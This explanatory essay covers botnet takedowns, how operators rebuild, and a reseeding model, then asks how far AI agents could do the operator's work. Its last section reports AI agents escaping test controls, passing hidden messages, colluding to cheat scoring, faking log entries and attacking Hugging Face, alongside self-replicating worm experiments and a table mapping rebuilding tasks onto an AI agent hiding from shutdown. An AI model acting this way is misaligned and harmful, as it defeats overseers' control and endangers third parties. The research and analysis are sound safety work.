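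The researchers used two terms from criminology to describe how the operators responded. Displacement means that offenders change their methods or targets to get around an intervention. Defiance means that they commit more crime in retaliation, usually because they see the intervention as unjust or excessive.

In autumn 2015, the authorities spent about two months redirecting traffic from the banking malware Dridex to sinkholes, while its operators used more and more servers to deliver it. The growth continued until the end of February 2016, with servers in up to 35 countries. Many of the new servers were in the United States and some were in Britain, the two countries leading the action. Some copies of Dridex also began installing other malware, including competing banking programs.

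The growth may reflect defiance, but it may also have been a recovery from earlier actions against Dridex. Police arrested one of its operators in August 2015, and Britain carried out an earlier sinkhole operation in September. The Symantec records begin on 1 October, so they include no normal period for comparison. Ife and colleagues also point out that the sinkholes may have affected control servers, while their data covered the servers that delivered the malware.

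After police and companies seized and sinkholed Dorkbot's servers in early December 2015, its operators used fewer delivery servers for a short time, but the number of downloads hardly changed. The main delivery server moved from Germany to Poland, then to France and the Netherlands. These moves may have been routine rotation rather than a response to the takedown, because the first came in mid-November, about three weeks before it.

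Upatre's activity fell sharply in the weeks after Russian police arrested Dyre's operators in November 2015. Until the arrests, it had spread mainly through ordinary email services. In April 2016 it switched to a file-sharing site and Russian domain names that a program had probably generated. The researchers found 139 such names on a single day. They call this change displacement too, although it came five months after the arrests and may have been unrelated to them.

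The study therefore shows that all three kinds of malware remained in circulation, but it is weak evidence about the takedowns' effects because it tracked each malware family as a whole and could not separate the original operators from other people using the same code.

### Websites that sell DDoS attacks

The clearest measurements are of "booters", websites where anyone can order a DDoS attack for a few dollars a month. Some booters use botnets, but many send forged requests to other people's servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim.

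In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the December seizures. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose and test the targets. The seized domains led to a web page the team ran, so the researchers could see who was still trying to visit.

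Vu and colleagues compared four sets of attack records. Two came from decoy servers that pose as machines an attacker could misuse. After the December seizures, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 in one set of decoy records and from 80,000 to 40,000 in the other. NETSCOUT, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, recorded a drop from roughly 100,000 a week to 70,000 in the type of attack that booters typically sell. The booters' own published totals fell from about 55 million to 45 million. Overall, the team estimated that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent.

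The fall in DDoS attacks after the December takedown lasted six weeks at most. Even that may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The seizures in May had no statistically significant effect in any of the datasets.

The seized websites did much worse than these totals suggest. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May returned, typically within two days. But most of their customers didn't follow. Traffic to the sites seized in December fell from 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the seizures to around 5,000 at their replacements.

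The number of attacks recovered anyway because customers had alternatives. About a quarter of visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, so they already knew of several booters. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of takedowns, and new small ones opened. So a takedown can ruin particular sellers without reducing total crime for long.

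As part of the operation, Britain's National Crime Agency also tried to frighten customers by setting up fake booters that warned people who registered. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. Vu and colleagues read 1,704 related posts on Hack Forums, a large discussion site for amateur hackers. Five years earlier, users had mostly doubted that British police had the skill to catch them. This time, more of them expected arrests, some warned others about the fake sites, and few still claimed that booters were legal. The number of posts was small, and people who had stopped worrying may also have stopped posting. Some operators left the business, including one who offered his booter's source code for sale.

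These return times don't apply to botnets. A booter is mainly a website, so its operator can buy a new domain and reopen in an afternoon. An operator who has lost a botnet's infected machines has to infect new ones, which took Emotet's operators months.

### Return times of six botnets

The table gives the time between each takedown and the first public sign that the operators, or at least the malware, had returned.

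| Botnet | Takedown | First sign of return | Days between | Scale before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | About 26 January 2021 | New samples, 14 November 2021 | 292 | Average of 40,000 bots a day in 2019, about 6,400 in March 2022. Later estimates are higher but less reliable. |
| TrickBot | 12 October 2020 | 59 attempted replacement servers by 18 October | 6 at most | More than a million devices from 2016 to October 2020, more than 140,000 victims in the following 11 months |
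| Qakbot | 25 August 2023 | New version, 11 December 2023 | 108 | About 700,000 computers over nine months, then one small campaign and a few samples |
| Lumma | May 2025 | Developer's forum post, 24 May, followed by new control addresses | Days to weeks | Attempted infections dipped slightly and were back to normal by July |
| Danabot | 22 May 2025 | New version, 10 November 2025 | 172 | No reliable figures |
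| Kimwolf (domains only) | December 2025 | Version 7, found on 3 February 2026 | About 60 at most | 1.83 million internet addresses on 4 December, later size unknown |
| Kimwolf | 19 March 2026 | None confirmed | – | More than three million devices, including three other botnets, before the seizure. Size afterwards unknown. |

The operations took between a few days and almost ten months to return. TrickBot and Lumma returned fastest, and their operators still had working equipment or could quickly replace it. Emotet's operators had lost all their bots and took longest. This fits the idea that infected machines are the hardest asset to replace, but there are only a handful of cases. Qakbot's operators also lost their bots, yet they released a new version within four months.

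A quick return after a takedown is weak evidence of how much of a botnet came back. The return dates for Qakbot and Danabot show only when new versions of the malware appeared, and Lumma's quick recovery refers to its customers' attempts to infect computers. Only Emotet has comparable counts of bots from before and after its takedown.

### Why nobody knows what share returns

These six botnets can't be used to estimate how often botnets return, because most of them became well known partly by coming back. Security companies immediately publish the discovery of a new version of an old botnet, but hardly anyone reports that a botnet is still gone.

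Vu and colleagues could count the booters that disappeared without an announcement because they had a list of every seized booter and checked the market each Monday. After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters (52 per cent) came back. Of the 23 that didn't, only two announced that they were giving up, and the other 21 disappeared. An observer who relied on announcements would have seen 25 returns and two closures, and wrongly concluded that nearly every booter comes back.

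Police tend to target large and harmful botnets, whose operators are probably richer and more skilled than most. Ife and colleagues warn that results from such botnets may not apply to the rest. Counting only malware names can have the opposite effect and make recovery look rarer than it is, because a botnet's people or code can carry on under another name. Someone counting this way would record Dyre as a permanent success, although TrickBot took its place.

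Nobody seems to have published a complete list of botnet takedowns that gives the share that returned, so any percentage for botnets in general would be a guess. Ife and colleagues mention a database of 19 takedowns from 2008 to 2014, but as far as they knew in 2021, its author had not released it. Nadji and colleagues examined three cases. Edwards covered 12, but he measured the number of spam senders worldwide, which can rise even if the botnet that was taken down never returns.

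Anyone who compiles a list of successful takedowns will have to decide how long a botnet must be gone before it counts as dead. Emotet would have been on the list in October 2021, nine months after police took over its servers, but it returned the next month.

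## Why some botnets stay down

Nobody knows what share of botnets return, but we can study why particular ones stayed down. A simple first model separates the bots that operators have on a given day from whatever supplies new ones.

### A model of reseeding

Suppose that each bot infects λ new machines a day on average. Each day a fraction μ of the bots drops out, for example because their owners clean or replace them. The operators also reseed the botnet with ν machines a day from outside, by sending email from rented servers or paying another gang to install their malware. If the operators control N bots, that number changes at the rate

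$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \lambda N - \mu N + \nu$$

When λ is below μ and the operators add nothing, the botnet loses a constant proportion of its bots each day and dies out. When they keep adding machines, it settles at an average size where gains and losses balance:

$$N^* = \frac{\nu}{\mu-\lambda}$$

A botnet that starts with $N_0$ bots has, after t days,

$$N(t) = N^* + (N_0 - N^*)\,e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$$

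Consider a hypothetical botnet with λ = 0.05, μ = 0.10 and ν = 500 machines a day, which settles at 10,000 bots. If police clean all of them but do nothing else, the operators have about 7,800 bots again after 30 days. If police instead stop the reseeding without cleaning any machines, a botnet of 100,000 shrinks to about 1,100 in 90 days.

Cleaning the machines once changes only the starting number of infected machines. To keep the botnet small, defenders must change at least one of the rates. Patches lower λ, faster cleaning raises μ, and arresting whoever pays for new infections may bring ν to zero. A sinkhole changes none of these rates. But while defenders keep it running, machines newly infected with the same version of the malware will contact it too, so the operators need a new version.

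Operators can push the rates the other way, raising λ with more convincing emails and lowering μ with malware that switches off antivirus software. The table again uses illustrative numbers, this time to show how a botnet would recover after police had removed every bot.

| What the operators change | Bots after 30 days | Bots after 90 days | Long-run size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (λ = 0.05, μ = 0.10, ν = 500) | 7,800 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
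| They add twice as many machines (ν = 1,000) | 15,500 | 19,800 | 20,000 |
| The malware spreads faster (λ = 0.08) | 11,300 | 20,900 | 25,000 |
| The malware is harder to remove (μ = 0.07) | 11,300 | 20,900 | 25,000 |
| It spreads faster and is harder to remove (λ = 0.08, μ = 0.07) | 17,500 | 73,000 | Grows until it runs out of vulnerable machines |

Adding machines makes a botnet grow faster at first, but improving the malware eventually makes it larger. In the last row, λ exceeds μ, so the botnet would keep growing even if the operators stopped adding machines.

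### Conficker after its author lost control

Conficker's author made such changes quickly. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, dates the first version to 21 November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. A second version in late December also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, and disabled popular antivirus programs. By one estimate, 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

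Early versions of Conficker looked for orders at 250 new domain names a day. When a coalition of defenders, the Conficker Working Group, began registering those names first, its author raised the number to 50,000 and added a way for bots to update one another.

Conficker's author did regain some control. According to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, the defenders made small mistakes twice in March 2009, which let the author update part of the botnet. The Rendon Group estimates that nearly a million machines received the new version, known as C. In April some of these machines installed Waledac, another group's spam malware, which was a form of reseeding for Waledac's operator. They also installed a fake antivirus program, for which close to a million people paid $50 to $100. The component that installed these programs was set to delete itself on 3 May, which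 suggests that the author had rented out the botnet.

The defenders went on registering domains, and the author eventually abandoned the botnet. Yet almost a million machines were still infected six years later. Asghari and colleagues studied the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014 in 62 countries. To limit double counting, they used the number of addresses that contacted the sinkhole in an average hour. They then fitted a curve to each country's figures. After a peak of $H$ bots at time $t_P$, the number falls as

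$$\text{bots}(t) = H e^{-\gamma(t-t_P)}$$

Here γ corresponds to μ − λ in the reseeding model when ν is zero. Its median value was 0.009 a week, which means infections fell by 37 per cent a year and took about 18 months to halve. In the illustrative example, μ − λ was almost 40 times larger.

Conficker infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after defenders started blocking its domains. Conficker didn't need orders to spread, so cutting off its author left λ unchanged. In mid-2011 police arrested several people linked to the fake antivirus business, but infections had already begun to fall.

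The different versions offer a rough test of how much this self-copying mattered. The Rendon Group's comparison lists no way for version C to break into new machines. The number of addresses with version C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, a decline of roughly 3 per cent a week. The earlier versions, which could still spread, levelled off at about six million addresses. This fits the model, although the machines that received version C may have differed in other ways.

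Governments and internet providers tried to raise μ, with little success. Several countries had set up national centers to warn the owners of infected computers and help clean the machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no significant difference between these countries and the rest in how fast infections declined (p = 0.54). Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data to internet providers. The providers may have ignored it because the bots no longer seemed dangerous.

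The author's reasons for giving up are unknown. Some people the Rendon Group interviewed thought the attention from the press and security experts had frightened the author. According to the report, the author also did not seem to have tried very hard to use the botnet.

The defenders' persistence also mattered, as an earlier attempt against the spam botnet Srizbi suggests. After the McColo shutdown in 2008, the security company FireEye registered the domain names that Srizbi's bots would try next. FireEye could no longer afford this after about two weeks, and Srizbi's operators regained control. The Conficker Working Group used the same method but shared the work among many organizations.

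### Mozi's survival without maintenance

Conficker declined slowly without an operator, but Mozi hardly seems to be declining at all. It infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, which spread it to others. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent the bots an update that shut the malware down. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, monitored what was left for ten months in 2025. They still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study, and the total stayed fairly steady.

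Nobody appeared to be maintaining Mozi. It used no vulnerability discovered after 2022, and the researchers saw no new versions or commands. The average infection they tracked lasted 49 hours, so Mozi must lose and replace roughly half its infections each day. Some of the replacements are probably devices that recovered and were reinfected.

With ν at zero, a steady botnet must have λ equal to μ. This would be an odd coincidence if λ were a fixed number, but λ depends on how many vulnerable devices are still uninfected. If there are $K$ vulnerable devices in total, and each bot infects $\lambda_0$ new ones a day when hardly any are infected, a slightly better model is

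$$\lambda = \lambda_0\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

The botnet then settles where λ equals μ, at

$$N = K\left(1-\frac{\mu}{\lambda_0}\right)$$

If defenders clean some of the devices, the remaining bots find victims more easily and the botnet grows back. It dies out only if $\lambda_0$ is below $\mu$ or the vulnerable devices disappear. The number of computers open to Conficker must have fallen as owners replaced Windows XP, but people seem to keep connecting old devices that Mozi can infect. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 in 2025, and Mohammed and colleagues suspect that newly connected old equipment caused the increase.

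Mozi has stayed down only in the sense that nobody is using it. Its bots still run the last commands they received, and the researchers think its operators could revive it.

### Kelihos before and after the arrest

Levashov, by contrast, kept rebuilding Kelihos until his arrest. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* counts four successful takeovers of the botnet, all of which corrupted the bots' contact lists. After each of the first three, he bought new infections and started again from nothing. In 2012, security companies took control of more than 110,000 machines, and a new version began rebuilding the botnet within hours, according to Silicon UK's *US Dismantles Kelihos Botnet After ‘Spam Kingpin’ Arrest*.

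Levashov could do this because his supply of new machines didn't depend on the old ones. He ran a pay-per-install program and gave each affiliate a copy of Kelihos with a unique tag. When a newly infected machine contacted his servers, the tag identified which affiliate to pay. In the model, the defenders had cut N to zero three times without changing ν.

The developers also tried to make Kelihos harder to take over. They added several layers of encryption and a list of 1,403 addresses that bots had to ignore, and they digitally signed the list of control servers. But bots still trusted the contact lists they swapped with other machines, which CrowdStrike calls a fatal weakness. The defenders exploited this weakness again in 2017.

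This time the authorities also had Levashov in custody. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Peter Levashov*, Spanish police arrested him in Barcelona on 7 April 2017, when at least 50,000 computers were infected. The authorities began blocking Kelihos domains the next day. He later pleaded guilty and admitted running Kelihos and its two predecessors, and in July 2021 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served.

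Kelihos is the best evidence that an arrest can keep a botnet down. All four takeovers used the same weakness against the same operator, Levashov, but only the fourth, which came with his arrest, lasted. CrowdStrike thinks somebody else wrote the malware, so the arrest probably left at least one person who could have continued with it, though that person would also have needed Levashov's affiliates and customers.

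The comparison is imperfect because Kelihos may already have been in decline. CrowdStrike estimates that the botnet's last version had about 40,000 bots, far fewer than in 2012. Levashov might not have rebuilt it a fourth time even if he had stayed free.

Levashov's arrest ended Kelihos, but it is unclear how much it reduced spam, because his customers seem to have found other suppliers. Three days after the arrest, a competitor advertised his own spam service in a forum discussion about it. A rival botnet that CrowdStrike calls CraP2P later sent dating and stock-market spam that Kelihos used to send. Vu and colleagues warn that arresting individuals may simply help competitors when criminals can buy the same service elsewhere.

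### Mariposa's operators regain their domains

Mariposa's operators also tried to rebuild, and one of them gave himself away in the process. On 23 December 2009, defenders took over all the botnet's remaining control domains at once. The operators had released new malware by the next day, according to a timeline by Bustamante (2010) of the security company Panda.

A month later, Mariposa's operators regained one of their domains by bribing an employee of a European domain registrar. Dark Reading's *Another Botnet Gets Dismantled, But This Time With Arrests* puts the bribe at 500 euros. According to Defence Intelligence (2010), the Canadian company that had discovered Mariposa, the employee was entry-level and the registrar was working with the defenders. The operators used the bots they had recovered to attack Defence Intelligence's network. By 25 January, the registrar had fired the employee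 and the defenders had control again.

The operators normally hid their location by connecting through anonymous virtual private networks. According to The Register (2010), their leader, known as Netkairo, panicked after the December takedown and connected directly from his home computer, which led police to him.

Bustamante dates Netkairo's arrest to 3 February, but the arrest did not end the botnet. A week later Netkairo recovered another control domain, so he must have been free or had help. The final shutdown came on 24 February, when police arrested two more suspected operators.

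The operators were not locked up for long. On 22 March, Netkairo and one of the others went to Panda's office and asked for jobs as security researchers, according to Krebs on Security (2010). If Mariposa stayed down after that, it was probably because the police now knew who the operators were, and any attempt to rebuild it would have been easy to trace.

### GameOver Zeus and the case against arrests

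GameOver Zeus is usually the main counterexample to the claim that only arrests keep a botnet down. In the common account, it never regained its former size after the 2014 operation, although its alleged operator remained free.

Measurements by Asghari and colleagues are a reason for some caution about this account. During six weeks at the end of 2014, almost 1.9 million internet addresses contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole, a server run by defenders. The number of infected computers was lower than that, but many were still infected months after the operation. The figure doesn't measure how many bots the operator still controlled, because the machines were contacting the defenders' server. In 2015, Asghari and colleagues described the sinkholing as a tug of war between attackers and defenders rather than a final takedown.

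If the common account is right, GameOver Zeus shows that a botnet can stay down without an arrest. It would be weaker evidence that the 2014 operation made rebuilding impossible, because the operator might have tried and failed, decided he had made enough money, or moved to other work. Bot counts would look much the same in each case.

Arrests can keep a botnet down, but so can other things, as two better-documented cases also show. Conficker's author lost control of the botnet before police had arrested anyone for it. Qakbot stayed small even though its alleged leader was free.

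### Safe havens

Operators who live in countries that won't extradite them can keep trying to rebuild for years. American prosecutors had charged Levashov in two botnet cases before 2017, according to Nextgov's *Feds make arrest in decade-long botnet probe* (2017). He was a Russian citizen, and police could arrest him only because he had gone to Barcelona on holiday, according to Dark Reading's *One of World's Most Wanted and Prolific Alleged Spammers Arrested* (2017). He admitted in his plea that he had been running botnets since the late 1990s.

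Members of criminal forums thought Levashov had connections to Russia's security services, but CrowdStrike found no clear evidence of this. While fighting extradition, he told a Spanish court that he had gathered information on the opposition for the ruling party, United Russia, but the party denied this.

Some malware doesn't infect computers in its author's country, perhaps to avoid attention from the local police. The first version of Conficker avoided computers with Ukrainian keyboards, which led some analysts to suspect that the author lived in Ukraine and didn't want to break the law there. The next version no longer avoided those computers.

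Authorities in a safe haven sometimes arrest botnet operators, as Russia's did with Dyre's operators in 2015. But foreign police can't count on such arrests, so they need another way to reduce the supply of new bots when the operators never travel.

### Other reasons for staying down

Losing partners would help keep a botnet down. Emotet's operators rebuilt with a partner's help, while Qakbot's operators apparently had no such help and didn't rebuild, but the two groups differed in other ways. Levashov didn't need a partner's help because he had his own affiliates. There doesn't seem to be a case in which operators lost only their partners, so it's hard to say how much this matters by itself.

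Exposing a botnet's operators probably matters more than the modest effort it takes defenders would suggest. It may have kept Mariposa's operators from starting again, and it hurt Lumma's business for a few weeks. Exposure works best on people who can be arrested or who depend on customers' trust.

Better defenses explain some of the decline in infections, but less than one might expect. A patch against Conficker was available before the worm appeared, and the national cleaning programs made no visible difference. Blocking the domains Conficker used worked much faster, because it cut the worm's author off from the infected machines without having to clean them.

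Some botnets stay down because their operators find better opportunities elsewhere. Conti absorbed TrickBot's developers, and Qakbot's leaders allegedly turned to spam bombing. In the model, this is equivalent to an arrest because ν falls to zero in both cases. It differs for victims, since operators who abandon a botnet may go on to commit other crimes.

Of these explanations, arrest has the clearest evidence, which comes from Kelihos. But the cases fit a broader explanation, that a botnet stays down when nobody is both able and willing to keep rebuilding it, or when defenders block its control channel for longer than the operators keep trying.

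### What the model leaves out

ν is fixed in the model, but operators have to pay for new infections. If they pay out of what their bots earn, a takedown also cuts the money available for rebuilding, and recovery will be slower than the model predicts. Operators with savings can avoid this slowdown, which is a good reason for police to seize cryptocurrency along with servers. An operator will also stop paying for new infections if a new bot costs more than it is likely to earn before defenders find it.

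Competition can help or hurt a botnet that is trying to return. Machines that one gang loses remain vulnerable, so its rivals can infect them too. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the addresses in the GameOver Zeus sinkhole also appeared in Conficker's, though the overlap was 6 per cent when they compared the lists day by day. The same computer can evidently belong to more than one botnet. Customers are harder to share, and an operator who returns after several months may have lost them to a rival.

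The model also leaves out what defenders learn, because it holds λ and μ constant. The Conficker Working Group learned from FireEye's failure with Srizbi. Once researchers had worked out how to corrupt Kelihos's contact lists, they could use the same approach on each new version, and a related method worked on Sality in 2026. Operators can change their malware within days, as Conficker's author and Levashov did, but defenders can use what they learn from one botnet against the next.

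## How far AI agents can do the operator's work

Rebuilding a botnet takes more than programming. The cases so far show six tasks that somebody had to do.

| Task | Example from the botnets | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a loss | TrickBot's operators tried to add 59 servers within days of losing the first ones. | Detecting that copies have stopped, and working out why |
| Finding new machines | Levashov paid affiliates to infect computers. | Breaking into or renting computers that can run a copy |
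| Changing the code | Emotet came back with new encryption keys. | Rewriting its own software when a method stops working |
| Obtaining servers and money | Emotet's group spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure in two years. | Paying for computing power or stealing it |
| Keeping partners | TrickBot's operators installed Emotet on their bots. | Getting help from other agents or from people |
| Avoiding arrest | Mariposa's leader hid his location until he once connected from home. | Staying hidden from anyone who could switch it off |

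### Finding and infecting new machines

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that used a language model instead of a fixed list of attacks. The model examined each machine it could reach, looked for a weakness and, if it got in, installed a copy of the worm. The model was open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without its developer's permission. It was small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs language models.

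The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. Each time, the worm ran for seven days without human help. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.

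Only 44 per cent of the worm's individual attacks gave it control of the machine, and most failures came from errors in the code it wrote, not from a poor choice of method. It still reached most of the network because different copies kept trying the same machines, but these repeated attempts made it slow for a worm. It needed about five days to reach half of a small network, whereas WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

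The network was also much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one vulnerability that the researchers had planted, none ran antivirus or other active defenses, and each could contact all the others. The experiment shows that a small, freely available model can find and exploit known weaknesses in many kinds of machine, but not how far the worm would spread through a company that defended itself.

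In the main runs, the copies sent their requests to a shared pool of GPUs instead of each running the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could copy everything, including the model. The researchers told an agent to break into a named server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the new copy running. The server had one easy vulnerability and no defenses, and it stored its login details where few real servers would.

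| Model controlling the agent | Type | Runs without a refusal | Share that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed, May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed, February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Closed, August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed, March 2026 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves, because their developers keep the weights private. They copied a Qwen model instead, so the 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 measures how often it installed another model. The percentages also leave out runs where the model refused the task. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times and produced a working copy in only 7 per cent of all its runs.

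In one demonstration, a single instruction led Qwen3.6-27B to copy itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had set up the route in advance, so the agents did not have to search the internet for victims.

Longer chains were less reliable in the laboratory. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts on the first server, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. Each server had a different vulnerability. If every copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three. Copies that could keep trying would do much better, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did.

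### Noticing failures and changing methods

The worm detected failure partly through ordinary software that Guan and colleagues had written around the model. Without it, the model tended to repeat failed approaches. The software counted failures and made the model try something else. It also checked that the model actually had access to a machine before letting it move on. Other tools handled most of the copying, and with their help the worm installed a working copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over.

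Human developers had therefore done some of the operator's work in advance, but they had to do it only once because every copy carried the same software.

The worm could also exploit vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training data ended. The researchers added three machines with such vulnerabilities, which had become public in April and May 2026. Using public documents about those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Conficker, by contrast, could not spread in a new way until its author wrote a new version.

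Several times, the worm also changed its own code after an attack or a copy failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore could not trust its logs and had to check the machines independently.

AI agents can still recover from a failed attack more easily than they can work out what happened in a takedown. An agent that loses contact with its copies would have to determine whether they had crashed, been removed by defenders, or been turned into a trap. When a GPU stopped responding, the worm sent its queries to another one, but it did so by a fixed rule, whatever the cause. Emotet's operators, by contrast, understood their takedown well enough to replace their keys.

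### Obtaining computing power and money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench in 2025 to measure the separate skills that self-replication requires. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining computing power, money and a model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine it runs on. Air and colleagues report that in 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

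AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of these groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at early steps, such as buying computing power from a cloud company, and worse at installing copies and keeping access.

AISI thought these models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI also had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

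AISI's scores stop in the third quarter of 2025, and models have probably become better at the late steps since then. In Palisade's tests, Opus 4 took control of the target in every run but rarely managed to install a working copy. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually did both. But Palisade gave its agents a suitable computer to attack, so these results are weak evidence of whether an agent could find or pay for one.

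### The hardware a copy needs

Ordinary bots can run on almost any device, even routers and TV boxes, but the model that Guan and colleagues used needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the larger Qwen model needed two of them. The larger model's weights are about 119 gigabytes. Copying them would take about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection and more than two and a half hours over a 100-megabit one.

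Few servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that an agent can reach and break into.

Guan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by letting copies on weak machines send their queries to copies on machines with GPUs. Only 5 of the 33 machines in their network counted as GPU machines, but the worm could still use the others to reach new victims. In a separate test with real GPUs, it installed and started both the model and a new copy of itself in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

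This arrangement brings back some of the weakness of a command-and-control server. The worm can survive the loss of one GPU machine because its copies switch to another. But if defenders found and cleaned all the GPU machines, the remaining copies could no longer plan unless the worm had GPUs elsewhere.

An agent could also rent its hardware. Air and colleagues put the price of a suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour. Emotet's group spent $500,000 over two years, which would have rented 14 to 28 of these GPUs for the same period. With that money, the group ran a botnet of more than a million computers, whose owners paid for the hardware and electricity.

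An agent can instead use a model that a company runs on its own servers. It then needs little hardware and can copy itself by copying only its text files, but the company can close its account. An agent that runs an open-weight model itself avoids that risk but needs more hardware, though this may become less of a constraint as small models improve. Both smaller Qwen models that produced working copies are within the size range that Epoch AI, a research group, considers suitable for consumer GPUs.

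### Cooperation in the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence of agents working together outside a laboratory comes from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

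The agents were also supposed to work separately. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed.

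The agents divided up the work much as a criminal group might. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the other agents. They used agreed words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another, although this sometimes failed. METR thought that together they achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

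Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to Hugging Face. The successful ones gradually opened a way in. Guan and colleagues also saw that agents can fail many times and still succeed if each attempt uses few resources and the next one follows quickly.

The incident is weaker evidence about whether AI agents can keep partners. About 95 per cent of the agents were instances of the same internal OpenAI model, and all of them shared the goal of cheating the same test. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. By contrast, the groups behind TrickBot and Emotet ran separate businesses, and either could have decided that the arrangement was no longer profitable.

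The attack also depended on OpenAI, which had started the agents and provided their computing power. Many runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR used AI agents to read most of the records and warns that they made mistakes, so the broad account is more reliable than the details.

### Hiding from defenders

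Police can't imprison an AI agent, but people can switch off the computers it runs on. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to hide, and it left regular traces that a company could detect. They expect a criminal could get the same kind of model to work on concealment, but did not test this.

Copying a model also creates unusual traffic and GPU activity, though a company that already works with AI might not notice. Air and colleagues found that an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

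Some agents in OpenAI's tests tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but all were small trials meant to fool the automated scoring system, not people. METR found no case of an agent successfully deleting earlier evidence.

People missed or dismissed some of the warning signs. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the test was allowed to continue. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI later admitted some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*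 (2026).

### First spread and recovery

Guan and colleagues, like Palisade, measured how an agent spreads when nobody is trying to stop it. In terms of the reseeding model, they measured the rate at which copies make new ones (λ) while the rate at which copies are removed (μ) was close to zero. In the botnet cases, operators had to recover after defenders removed machines or cut them off, often while the defenders were still watching.

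Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies "can re-compromise remediated hosts". This is plausible, since their worm keeps trying machines it doesn't control, but they assumed a passive victim in their experiments. A defender who cleaned a machine would probably also fix the weakness that had let the worm in, and the worm would then need to find another weakness.

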